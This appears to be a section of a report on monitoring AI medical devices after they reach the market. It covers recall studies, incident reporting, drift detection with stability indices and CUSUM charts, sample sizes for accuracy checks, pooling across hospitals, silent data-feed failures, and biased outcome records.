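### Missing studies and use problems

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorization to August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorization. The researchers also recorded whether public documents described a clinical study of each device, and what problems appeared in MAUDE or in makers' safety notices in 18 European countries.

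Companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose documents left this unclear. The researchers then estimated how each characteristic affected the recall rate, holding the others constant. In this table, a hazard ratio of 2 would mean twice the rate of recall at any given time.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
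| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Reports with too little information to classify | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| No information on whether a clinical study existed | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

Only the interval for hardware excludes 1, the value for no effect. Ren and colleagues counted an association as evidence of higher risk if the probability of a ratio above 1 was at least 80%, a looser standard than the usual 95%. The missing-study result is therefore only weak evidence that untested devices do worse. No method could have given precise estimates with 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate factors. For a device with no clinical study and a use problem in a European notice, the researchers estimated a one-year recall risk of 49%, with an interval from 10% to 98%.

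The result for use problems has another weakness, because some of the link between European safety notices and recalls is probably one event counted twice. Makers use these notices to tell customers about a fix, so a notice is often the European part of the same recall. The analysis records only whether a problem ever appeared, not whether it appeared before the recall.

Still, use problems deserve attention. They appeared in reports or notices about 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than any other type of problem, but makers gave "use error" as the cause of only two of the 162 recalls in Chen and colleagues' tally. Hospital C's doctors treat an unflagged scan as clean, which could easily result in a complaint about use that never leads to a change in the product.

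Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no European notice. A hospital relying on incident reports would have had no warning about half of these devices.

### Why private companies have few recalls

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the 950 devices but had 91.8% of the recall events. Public companies had about 33 events per 100 devices, compared with about three for private companies. After adjustment for clinical validation, year of clearance and specialty, a public company's device had 5.9 times the odds of any recall (2.4 to 14.6).

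Most small vendors are private, so a start-up could present this as proof that its products are safer. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too fast. But other explanations fit the same figures, and each would need different data to test:

| Why private companies might have fewer recalls | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Their products are safer | Error rates, measured the same way at similar hospitals |
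| They have fewer users | Recalls per hospital or per thousand patients |
| They detect fewer of their faults | Outside audits that count the faults a company had missed |
| They sell less hardware | Recall rates for standalone software alone |

The hardware explanation has the best support. Scanners with built-in AI can also have hardware faults, such as overheating or loose screws, and large public manufacturers make many of these scanners. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 29 of 239 products that combined software with hardware (12.1%) and 14 of 664 standalone programs (2.1%). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. As an upper limit on its effect, if public companies made 53% of those 903 devices, including every one with hardware, and each product had the average recall rate for its type, public companies' devices would have about 3.5 times the odds of a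 recall. That is less than 5.9 but well inside the interval, so hardware could explain a large part of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

The number of users almost certainly matters too. Suppose a program has a subtle fault, and each hospital using it has a 2% chance per year of noticing and reporting it. A company with 300 hospitals has a 99.8% chance of hearing about the fault within a year, while a company with three has a 6% chance. Only the larger company is likely to issue a recall. Lee and colleagues had no figures on use, but the size of the recalls offers a clue. Each recall event at a public company covered about 10,500 units on average, compared with about 1,500 at a private one. A few very large recalls probably inflate the public-company average.

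Weaker detection is harder to separate from having fewer users, since customers find many of the faults. A small company may also fix faults without anyone recording a recall. The vendor of a cloud service can change a threshold for all its customers in an afternoon, and Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies had not labeled as recalls. Nobody has audited private vendors' tools to see how many faults the vendors missed, so weaker detection is a plausible but untested explanation.

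One piece of evidence suggests that private companies' products may be safer. Among recalls at private companies, 40% involved devices without clinical validation, compared with 78% at established public companies and 97% at smaller public ones. If private companies test more, their products may fail less. But private companies had only about 15 recall events, so the 40% represents about six. The comparison also leaves out devices that were never recalled, which are needed to tell whether private companies test more in general.

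*PROACTIVE-AI*, a dashboard that predicts which devices companies will recall, found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the strongest predictor. It presents this as independent support for Lee and colleagues' findings, but its model was built on the same dataset, so the agreement adds little evidence.

The private companies would therefore be expected to have this record even if their software were no better, because they sell mostly software and have fewer customers. A hospital should not count a start-up's clean recall history in its favor.

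### ECRI's reporting network

Since 1972, ECRI has run a free, confidential service through which health workers can report problems with medical technology. In August 2026 it added a pathway for AI errors. Its staff sort and investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to makers, hospitals and regulators. FDA has now also hired ECRI to build a surveillance system for AI.

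The network closes some of the gaps in FDA's system. It accepts reports of errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. It also takes reports on AI tools in general, including note-writing software, which FDA mostly does not regulate. Such software was the kind of AI that people in ECRI's survey encountered most often (37%). Someone outside the company investigates each report, whereas FDA's rules largely leave the company to investigate itself.

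Suppose hospital B reports that its flags stopped after a technician renamed the head scans. ECRI could reproduce the fault and warn every hospital that uses similar routing rules, including customers of other vendors. One good report is enough for this, because ECRI needs to establish only that the fault exists and how it happens. Similarly, FDA received a report that Sonio Detect, an ultrasound program owned by Samsung Medison, labeled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. Anyone with the program and some images could check that claim, even if there were only one report.

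Voluntary reports, however many, would not show how often a tool errs, whether it is getting worse or whether it is worse than a competitor's. Sebin and Sebin (2026) observe in *From model failure to system harm* that such reports do not give the number of patients on whom staff used the tool, and rarely separate the AI's part from that of the hardware, the data feed or the user. The reporting rate also changes. ECRI publicly asked hospitals to report AI errors when it opened the new pathway, so any rise in reports after August 2026 may only reflect that request.

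Its survey has a similar limit. Nine percent of respondents, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, but this doesn't measure the share of AI outputs or hospitals involved in such errors.

Confidentiality is also weaker for a small vendor's customers. If ECRI contacts a company with only three hospital customers about a fault, the company can probably guess which one complained, so a hospital that depends on that company for support may prefer not to report the problem.

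### Zero reports and the error rate

*Unpacking Averages* (2024), by a lawyer at the firm Epstein Becker Green, compared five years of incident reports on AI devices with one year of reports on all devices. The AI products had fewer reports per device, and the lawyer saw no "early signs of broad, systemic concerns" and no need for stricter review. The lawyer acknowledged that the numbers were small and that there was no good count of devices in use.

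The argument depends on wrong AI outputs being as likely to be reported as broken devices. A pump that stops sets off an alarm beside the patient, but when an AI tool fails to flag a problem, staff see no sign of the failure.

The brain-bleed company's tool misses 180 bleeds a year. If radiologists notice the missing flag in a quarter of those cases, or 45, and tell the company about a tenth of the ones they notice, the company will get four or five complaints a year and may report none of them to FDA.

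Complaints can fall even while the new scanner causes more misses, if the radiologists at hospital A get tired of writing emails. They could also jump from four or five to 45 with no change in the tool, just because the company added a button that makes reporting easy.

The tool misses a bleed in one of every 100 scans, but with no reports in a year, the company can truthfully tell buyers that FDA has no record of any problem. If every miss produced a report, a year without one across the three hospitals' 18,000 scans would put the miss rate below about one in 6,000, with 95% confidence.

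## Detecting changes in data and accuracy

Incident reports can't give a tool's error rate, so a vendor that wants to know the rate has to measure it. The vendor can compare this month's scans and scores with earlier ones. This is quick and cheap and needs no diagnoses, but it raises alarms about harmless changes and misses some harmful ones. The vendor can also compare the scores with what radiologists found. This measures accuracy directly, but it needs confirmed cases and can take a year at a small hospital.

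### What can change

Let X be the data the tool receives about a patient, such as the pixels of a head scan, and let Y be 1 if the patient has a bleed and 0 if not. Drift can affect the distribution of the inputs, P(X), the frequency of the condition, P(Y), or the probability of a bleed given the scan, P(Y|X).

P(X), the distribution of scans the tool receives, changes if, for example, a hospital begins admitting patients from nursing homes and sends the tool more scans of old, shrunken brains. The correct reading of a given scan stays the same, but the tool may be less accurate on scans of this type.

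P(Y) changes if, for example, a hospital starts scanning more low-risk patients and the share of scanned patients with a bleed falls from 10% to 2%. In the earlier example, that difference cut the share of flags that were correct from 67% to 27%. If the model still gives flagged scans an average score of 0.67, it is no longer well calibrated.

P(Y|X) changes when the same inputs start to predict different outcomes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that was trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine. After vaccination, a patient with the same X-ray was much less likely to die, so the model would dangerously overestimate the risk. Michigan's sepsis alerts had a similar problem during the pandemic, when fever became a weaker sign of bacterial infection.

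Real changes often affect both P(X) and P(Y|X). Hospital A's new scanner changes P(X) because its images are smoother. It also changes P(Y|X), because a faint smudge that would have been noise on the old scanner may now be a bleed.

Monitoring that ignores outcomes cannot detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), when the inputs stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes an experiment on credit data that changed only the outcomes. Every monitor that worked without outcomes gave exactly the same values as before because the data it used had not changed. Few organizations seem to monitor for this kind of change. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) found plenty of attention to changes in inputs and predictions, but only two sources that monitored the link between inputs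 and outcomes.

### Comparing distributions

The population stability index, a standard tool in credit scoring, is a simple way to compare two distributions. The vendor sorts scores into bands and records the share of patients in each band during a baseline period (p) and during the current month (q). The index adds up one term per band:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Identical distributions give an index of 0. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is too small to matter and a value above 0.25 calls for investigation. The table shows the index for the brain-bleed tool in two situations.

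| Score band | Baseline | Scanner hides some bleeds | More low-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70.0% | 70.0% | 76.2% |
| Middle | 16.5% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Flagged | 13.5% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| PSI | | 0.001 | 0.05 |

In the scanner column, sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 80%. Since 10% of patients have a bleed, only 10 patients in 1,000 have moved from the flagged band to the middle one. The middle band adds 0.01 × ln(0.175 / 0.165), or 0.0006, to the index, and the flagged band adds 0.0008. In the last column, the share of patients with a bleed has fallen to 2%, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The index is about 40 times as large for this harmless change as for the harmful drop in sensitivity.

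Chance would hide the harmful change anyway, because comparing a month of 500 scans with a baseline year of 6,000 gives an average index of about 0.004 even when nothing has changed. The index would better detect a scanner that lowered everyone's scores, because most patients would then change bands.

A two-sample test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used a version suited to images. They turned each chest X-ray into a list of numbers and measured the distance between a set of 200 reference images and a set of 200 new ones. They then mixed all 400, split them at random into two groups 999 times, and counted how often a random split gave a distance at least as large. If none did, the p-value was 1 in 1,000.

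Tests on individual inputs are easier to interpret, because an alarm points to the input that changed. But running many of them produces many false alarms. Testing each of the 115 inputs of Bayesian Health's sepsis tool at the 5% level would produce about six false alarms every month if the tests were run monthly.

### When input drift predicted lost accuracy

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. They applied a model that looks for 14 findings to 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital group in Ontario. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 patients and the end of the first wave, both with some delay, while the model's average AUROC barely changed.

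The drift may have been harmless for the 14 findings, since the model never had to identify COVID-19, or the average may have hidden some harm. When Kore and colleagues artificially shifted the mix of patients between hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while accuracy on individual findings was more likely to change.

The same study shows why these tests suit large hospitals better. With 500 X-rays in each group, the test never came close to detecting a rise of any size in the share of male patients. With 4,000, it detected the rise once the share had increased by 40%. A hospital that takes 500 scans a month would need eight months to collect 4,000. Sensitivity also varied by age group. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%, and the researchers could not explain why.

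In other hospitals, drift did come with lost accuracy. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor compared the model's outputs over time without using patient outcomes. It raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after these changes, and by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change.

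When two of the hospitals upgraded their troponin test to a more sensitive version, the monitor found no shift. A vendor would probably have expected one, because a new assay seems like a bigger event than a change in ordering habits. But the study mostly examined events that the researchers already suspected of causing harm, so it provides little evidence about how often such a monitor raises false alarms.

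Badea and colleagues altered X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and lower contrast, and ran two public models on them. A monitor of image features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of the models' outputs in 52%. They also changed the models' internal representation of the images in a way that provably left every output unchanged. The feature monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did.

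They then checked whether the size of the drift predicted the size of the damage. For the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, the shift in the models' average probability predicted the damage with less than half the error of a simple guess, while image features did no better than the guess. For AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, image features did better than the probability shift, which was worse than guessing. A monitor that predicts damage to calibration may therefore be a poor predictor of damage to ranking. The altered images were artificial and both models were weak on this dataset, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, although the main result also held for two better models.

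Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation with 22 inputs in which a classifier's positive predictive value dropped from 0.78 to below 0.70 and no input monitor gave a reliable signal.

Kore and colleagues recommend using drift alarms to decide when to pay for an accuracy check, which is sensible for a small vendor. An alarm is a good reason to ask a hospital for 50 confirmed cases, but a poor reason to switch the tool off. A year without alarms doesn't show that the tool still works.

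### How many confirmed cases a check needs

Suppose a tool's sensitivity was 90% at launch and the company wants to know if it has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The usual formula for the number of confirmed positive cases is:

n = [1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk on a one-sided test, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance. The table converts this calculation and two similar ones into waiting times at hospitals where 2% of scans show a bleed.

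| Change to detect | Confirmed cases needed | 1,000 scans a month | 300 scans a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity from 90% to 80% | 69 with a bleed | 3.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Sensitivity from 90% to 85% | 253 with a bleed | 13 months | 42 months |
| Specificity from 95% to 93% | 822 without a bleed | under 1 month | 3 months |

These times assume that somebody confirms every bleed promptly, including the ones the tool missed. Late or wrong diagnoses make the wait longer.

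Detecting a fall in sensitivity half as large takes nearly four times as many cases. An increase in false flags shows up much sooner than an increase in missed bleeds, because most patients have no bleed. A small vendor may therefore have good evidence that its tool isn't sending radiologists more false flags than before, but almost none on whether it is missing more bleeds.

By the time the check finishes, each hospital would have about seven extra missed bleeds, though at the smaller one they would be spread over nearly a year. Among 69 bleeds, the tool would miss about seven at its original sensitivity and about 14 after its sensitivity fell.

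The company can also track calibration by comparing the sum of the scores, which is the expected number of bleeds if the scores are well calibrated, with the number radiologists found. If 1,000 scores add up to 100 and radiologists found 60 bleeds, the tool is overestimating the risk. This check catches changes in P(Y) that AUROC misses, but it is noisy at a small hospital. With six bleeds expected in a month, chance alone will produce anything from two to 11.

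Some newer methods try to estimate error rates from only a few confirmed cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small set of true labels with a large set guessed by a model. Suppose a program that reads radiology reports estimates that the tool was wrong on 6% of 1,000 scans. A radiologist checks 100 of them and finds nine errors where the program had found seven. The method adds the difference of two percentage points to the program's estimate and gets 8%. The paper tested the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, so its value for clinical tools is unproven.

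Another approach, described in a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), needs no confirmed cases. It compares a brain-bleed detector's results with those of five other models and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It doesn't need access to the detector's inner workings, so a hospital could use it on a vendor's product. But if a new scanner makes small bleeds fainter, all six models may miss the same ones, and the system wouldn't flag them.

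### Monthly checks and false alarms

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one test. A company that runs a separate test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if nothing has changed. If it tests each of three hospitals every month, the chance is 84%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% among the tests. With 12 tests, each gets a risk of about 0.4%, and the number of bleeds needed per test rises from 69 to about 127. The smaller hospital in the table would take 21 months to collect that many for one test.

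### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, updates a running total after every case, so it suits a company that wants to check its results often. *CUSUM*, a 2006 paper on tracking the results of medical procedures, describes a simple form. With a target success rate of 90%, each failure adds 0.9 to the total and each success subtracts 0.1. At the target rate, the additions and subtractions cancel out over time. At 80%, the total rises by 0.1 per case on average.

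Charts designed to raise alarms stop the running total from falling below zero, so that a long good period can't offset a later decline. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* bases each result's weight on how much more likely that result is under the bad rate than under the good one. If the good miss rate is 10% and the bad one is 20%, a miss adds ln(0.2 / 0.1), or 0.69, and a catch subtracts 0.12, so it takes about six catches to cancel one miss.

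A vendor could chart missed bleeds in a spreadsheet. Each missed bleed adds six points to a running total, each detected bleed subtracts one, the total never goes below zero, and 20 points trigger an alarm. Four misses in a row would set it off, while four misses spread evenly over 40 bleeds would not.

If sensitivity falls to 80%, this chart takes an average of 37 confirmed bleeds to raise an alarm. If sensitivity stays at 90%, it gives a false alarm about once every 247 bleeds. At the hospital with 300 scans a month, the chart would take about six months to detect the fall and would give a false alarm about every three and a half years. Raising the threshold to 24 points increases these averages to 46 and 429 bleeds.

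The chart is faster than the 69-case test partly because it allows more false alarms, with roughly a one-in-four chance of one over any stretch of 69 bleeds. That is reasonable if an alarm only leads someone to review the last few dozen cases.

For a measure that the company calculates once a day, such as specificity, the update rule for detecting a fall is:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + target − K − today's value)

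The allowance K keeps small fluctuations from adding up and is usually set to half the change the company wants to detect. The chart signals when S exceeds a threshold H, often four standard deviations of the daily values. If the target is 0.86, the standard deviation is 0.05, K is 0.03 and H is 0.20, a day at 0.78 adds 0.05 to S, and four such days in a row bring S to the threshold.

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues from the FDA and universities tested how these settings behave by simulating 1,000 runs in which a daily measure with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.05 fell from 0.86 to 0.83.

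| Threshold H | Allowance K | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SD | 0.6 SD | 27 days | 404 days |
| 5 SD | 0.6 SD | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 SD | 1 SD | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 SD | 1 SD | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The simulated fall was 0.6 SD, so the usual rule would have set K at 0.3 SD, which gives faster detection but more false alarms.

These delays depend on having a precise value every day. Estimating AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.05 takes roughly 20 confirmed positive cases. A hospital with six bleeds a month would need more than three months to plot one point and over seven years to plot 27. A chart that updates after each bleed suits such a hospital much better.

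Prathapan and colleagues also ran a mammography model on real images and, halfway through, applied a filter that removed noise. They tracked specificity because the dataset had too few cancers to track sensitivity. Specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876. At 100 exams a day, the chart detected the change in three to nine days, depending on the settings. A vendor watching only specificity would see an improvement, although a filter that makes the model call more images normal could also make it miss cancers.

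In July 2026 the group reported in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues) that the method can work without diagnoses. They charted the share of mammograms that the model called negative. The chart took about five days to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations and gave a false alarm about once every 293 days. With an average of 40 exams a day, the daily values were steady enough that there were almost no false alarms over 60 days. A vendor can draw this chart from its own logs, but it has the same weakness as the stability index, because a few missed bleeds hardly change the share of negative results.

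Charts can monitor the images too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) simulated a site that receives 100 CT images a day. After 30 days, the share of images taken from the wrong angle rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM signaled two days after the change. A simpler chart, which signals only when a single day's result is more than three standard deviations from the mean, did so on day 34. The researchers stress that an alarm shows that something has changed but not why. For example, an alarm set off by children's X-rays could equally have come from a new site or a different machine.

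Prathapan presented an FDA tool, AIM-CU, that chooses a monitoring chart's settings from the false-alarm rate a user will accept and estimates the resulting delay in detecting a change. This saves a company without a statistician some work, but the company still has to decide what false-alarm rate to accept. Prathapan and colleagues note that a chart needs an initial period of normal operation to establish the usual mean and variation. If a clinical tool performed badly at a new hospital from the first day, that bad performance would become the baseline. The company should compare the first months with its original study before relying on the chart.

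### Zero errors in a small review

Vendors often find no errors in a small sample, but they can still calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

If a tool catches all of the last 20 bleeds, its miss rate could still be nearly 15%, so the vendor hasn't shown that sensitivity is at least 90%. Showing that would take about 30 bleeds without a miss.

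Reviewing only the scans that the tool did not flag has the same problem. At a hospital where 10% of patients have a bleed and the tool catches 90% of them, about 1.2% of unflagged scans contain a missed bleed. A reviewer who checks 100 unflagged scans has a 31% chance of finding no missed bleeds. The rule also assumes a random sample. If the hospital sends the scans that are easiest to retrieve, the bound may be far too optimistic.

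### Pooling hospitals

Three hospitals that each see six bleeds a month can together collect 69 in under four months, while one hospital alone would need nearly a year. Pooling cases works when the fault is in the software itself and affects every customer equally.

Combining data from several hospitals works badly for detecting a fault at one of them. If hospital A's sensitivity falls to 80% while the other two stay at 90%, the combined figure falls only to about 87%. Detecting that drop takes about 550 bleeds, or two and a half years at 18 a month, whereas hospital A's own data would show the fall in under a year. A vendor with few customers should therefore keep a chart for each hospital as well as a combined one, even though the extra charts give more false alarms.

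Pooling usually means that patient data leave the hospital. For example, hospitals send de-identified AI results, radiology reports and information about each scan to Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry for AI tools. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, thousands of facilities already send data to the college's other registries, and many therefore have the necessary connections in place.

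In federated evaluation, patient data stay at each hospital, as in the four-system study of Epic's sepsis model. A coordinator sends each hospital the same evaluation program and gets back only summary results. For the brain-bleed tool, these could be four counts per month: bleeds caught, bleeds missed, false flags and correct negatives. The coordinator can use the counts to calculate sensitivity and specificity for each hospital and for all of them together. Calculating AUROC requires more detail, such as the number of patients with and without a bleed in each score band.

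*MedPerf* (Karargyris, 2021) described an open platform for testing medical AI this way. By August 2024, 51 institutions had registered data on the platform for a brain-tumor study, according to MLCommons, the industry consortium behind it. These projects evaluate models for research, whereas surveillance would have to repeat the evaluations every month for years.

FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* page lists a project on real-world monitoring through federated evaluation, along with projects on unusual inputs and data drift. The agency wants tools that manufacturers and hospitals can use to evaluate devices on patient data from several sites. The page reports no results and does not require hospitals to take part.

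In a trial reported in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts and ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on stored images. The images stayed at each trust, and a central dashboard received only summaries. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

For each finding, the platform estimated how often the AI should report it, given the patient's age and sex. A CUSUM chart tested for a doubling or halving of the odds of a report. The researchers set the chart's alarm limits by simulating 5,000 runs without drift. At the first trust, with 898 X-rays, the charts raised alarms for three findings from one vendor's tool and one from the other's.

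The researchers warn that some of these signals may be chance, because they ran many charts without adjusting for how many there were. Each chart had about a 5% risk of a false alarm, so 40 charts would produce about two false alarms. The platform used no confirmed diagnoses, so even a genuine signal would show only that the AI's answers had changed. The researchers could not analyze the inputs or the AI's answers at the second trust, because the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before they had extracted it.

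Small hospitals are also harder to monitor because very low summary counts can identify patients. The Toronto researchers withheld any count of ten or fewer for this reason. Under that rule, a hospital with six bleeds a month could not report its monthly results. If it reported every six months, the number of bleeds caught would usually be high enough to report, but the number missed would still be too low at either 90% or 80% sensitivity.

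## Silent failures and missing outcomes

The tests in the previous section work only if the tool's data arrive as intended and somebody eventually learns what happened to each patient. A data feed can break without anyone noticing, and outcomes are often late, incomplete or unavailable to the vendor. When an alert leads to treatment that works, it changes the outcome that would have shown whether the alert was right.

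### Faults that lasted for years

In November 2009 the record system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston changed its internal code for amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid, from 40 to 7099. A reminder to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken the drug for a year still looked for code 40. The fault came to light in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients during a researcher's demonstration of the system. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that the system had failed to issue 9,774 reminders, 29% of the expected number.

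The reminder was a simple rule, not a trained model, but a model that reads drug codes from the same record would be just as vulnerable to a code change. The decline was hard to notice because patients already on the drug kept the old code and still set off the reminder, and new patients would not have set it off for a year anyway.

The team then graphed the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days. Somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so the rule could never be true. By the time the researchers found the gap, somebody else had removed the conditions without recording it.

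Faults that produce too many alerts come to light much faster than faults that stop alerts from appearing. When a drug-classification service failed after a server restart, the system began recommending aspirin-type drugs for patients who were already taking them. Users complained almost at once, although the repair took 19 days. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of these, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and only six from reports on alert performance. The sample was small and not representative, but a hospital that relies on users to report faults will seldom hear about missing alerts.

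Similar faults affect trained models. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model with 48 inputs to choose which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. In March 2023 it switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, a blood marker of tissue damage, and the test results began to shift. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) report in *A global log for medical AI* that Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs flagged the change in mid-2023. The harm would have been small. In a simulation, about 1% of patients had a risk score off by more than one percentage point after 18 months. A model that relied more heavily on this test could have made much larger errors.

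### Old results that look like good news

When a value is missing, many tools substitute the patient's last result or an average, which is usually normal. If a laboratory renames its lactate test, such a tool can stop receiving the results and go on scoring every patient as though their lactate were normal.

Noori and colleagues found a related problem with BEACON, a model at the University Hospital of Bern that warns intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so an old result lowered the predicted risk.

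At the bedside, this fault looks like the patient is improving. BEACON's developers tested for it before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their test excluded times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the fault occurs. The hospital could detect the fault only because it had logged all 223,840 predictions over 114 days, along with the data used to make them.

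Data cleaning can also hide faults. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, the records used to train CHARTwatch, a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care, included a body temperature of 6,932 °C. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes trimming such values to the range that covered the middle 98% of the training data, which for temperature was 34.8 to 38.3 °C. Trimming is a sensible way to handle typing errors, but it can hide a change of units. If a tool caps readings at 38.3 and the hospital's thermometers start sending Fahrenheit, a normal 98.6 becomes 38.3, every patient seems to have a mild fever, and no value reaching the model is out of range. Range checks therefore have to run on the raw data.

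### Simple checks and who can run them

Most of these faults need no statistics to detect, only a count or a comparison that somebody makes every day.

| Fault | Check | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory code renamed | Share of patients with no value for each input, before the software fills the gaps | Vendor |
| Unit or test kit changed | Median and range of each input, before cleaning | Vendor |
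| New scanner protocol | Scanner model and settings stored with each image, compared with those in the original study | Vendor, if the hospital leaves these details in the file |
| Data feed stops | Patients scored, compared with patients admitted | Vendor and hospital together |
| Scores no longer reach the record | Scores sent, compared with scores visible in the record | Hospital |
| Any of the above | A test patient with a known answer, sent through the whole chain daily | Hospital, using the vendor's expected answer |

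The University of California San Diego runs the second check on its own sepsis model, COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that compares the median of every input with limits taken from the training data. This would catch a unit change that affected all patients. If only one of a hospital's three laboratories changed its units, two-thirds of the values would stay the same and the median might barely move, so the vendor should split the check by laboratory or ward.

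COMPOSER also labels patients whose data look unlike its training data "indeterminate" and issues no alert for them. This reduces false alarms, but a corrupted feed could also stop alerts. The daily share of indeterminate patients is worth tracking too.

For a small customer, the number of scores shows a silent failure better than the number of alerts does. CHARTwatch sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day and none on 56 of its first 584 days, so a day without alerts was little evidence of a failure. The ward had about 84 patients a day, and that number rarely changed much. If the software scored 84 patients yesterday and 30 today, something is wrong. A day without flags would also be little evidence of a failure in the brain-bleed tool at a hospital with 500 scans a month, where it would send about two flags a day and none on roughly one day in ten.

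CHARTwatch's scripts also email the project team whenever one of them fails, and unplanned outages came to only 32.5 hours in those 584 days. But these emails don't catch a renamed code, because the software doesn't crash and runs normally on incomplete data.

A daily test patient checks the whole chain, through to the score appearing on a doctor's screen. But a test patient created at the Boston hospital in 2008 would have kept the old amiodarone code and passed every day until 2013, so someone has to enter a new test order each time through the same screens that doctors use. Staff also have to keep the test patient out of the real worklists and statistics.

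A vendor can do the first two checks on its own, from data it already receives. The last three need someone at the hospital with access to the record system, and a small hospital may have no one with the time. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans, which specify who must act when a metric changes and what they must do. The paper acknowledges that the effort and cost are a problem for poorer health systems. Comparing two daily counts is probably the part that a hospital with little money or staff can manage.

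### Late, selective and distant outcomes

Even with the data feed intact, the vendor needs to know which patients actually had the condition. Clalit's model predicts hospital admission over the following year, so nobody could have fully evaluated the first scores affected by the new test kit until March 2024. Input monitoring detected the change about nine months earlier.

Checking outcomes sooner biases the result, because patients who go home quickly have complete records first, while those with long stays, who are usually sicker, are missing. A vendor can avoid this by giving every patient the same follow-up period before counting anyone, but that delays the check further.

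Other outcomes are recorded only for patients who were tested. The mole company's software assesses 8,000 moles a year, of which 160 are melanomas, and refers 152 of those melanomas. If only referred patients have biopsies, the company's records contain only the 152 melanomas the software caught, and its measured sensitivity is 100%. If three of the eight missed melanomas are later found at other clinics and reported to the company, measured sensitivity falls to 98%, still above the true 95%.

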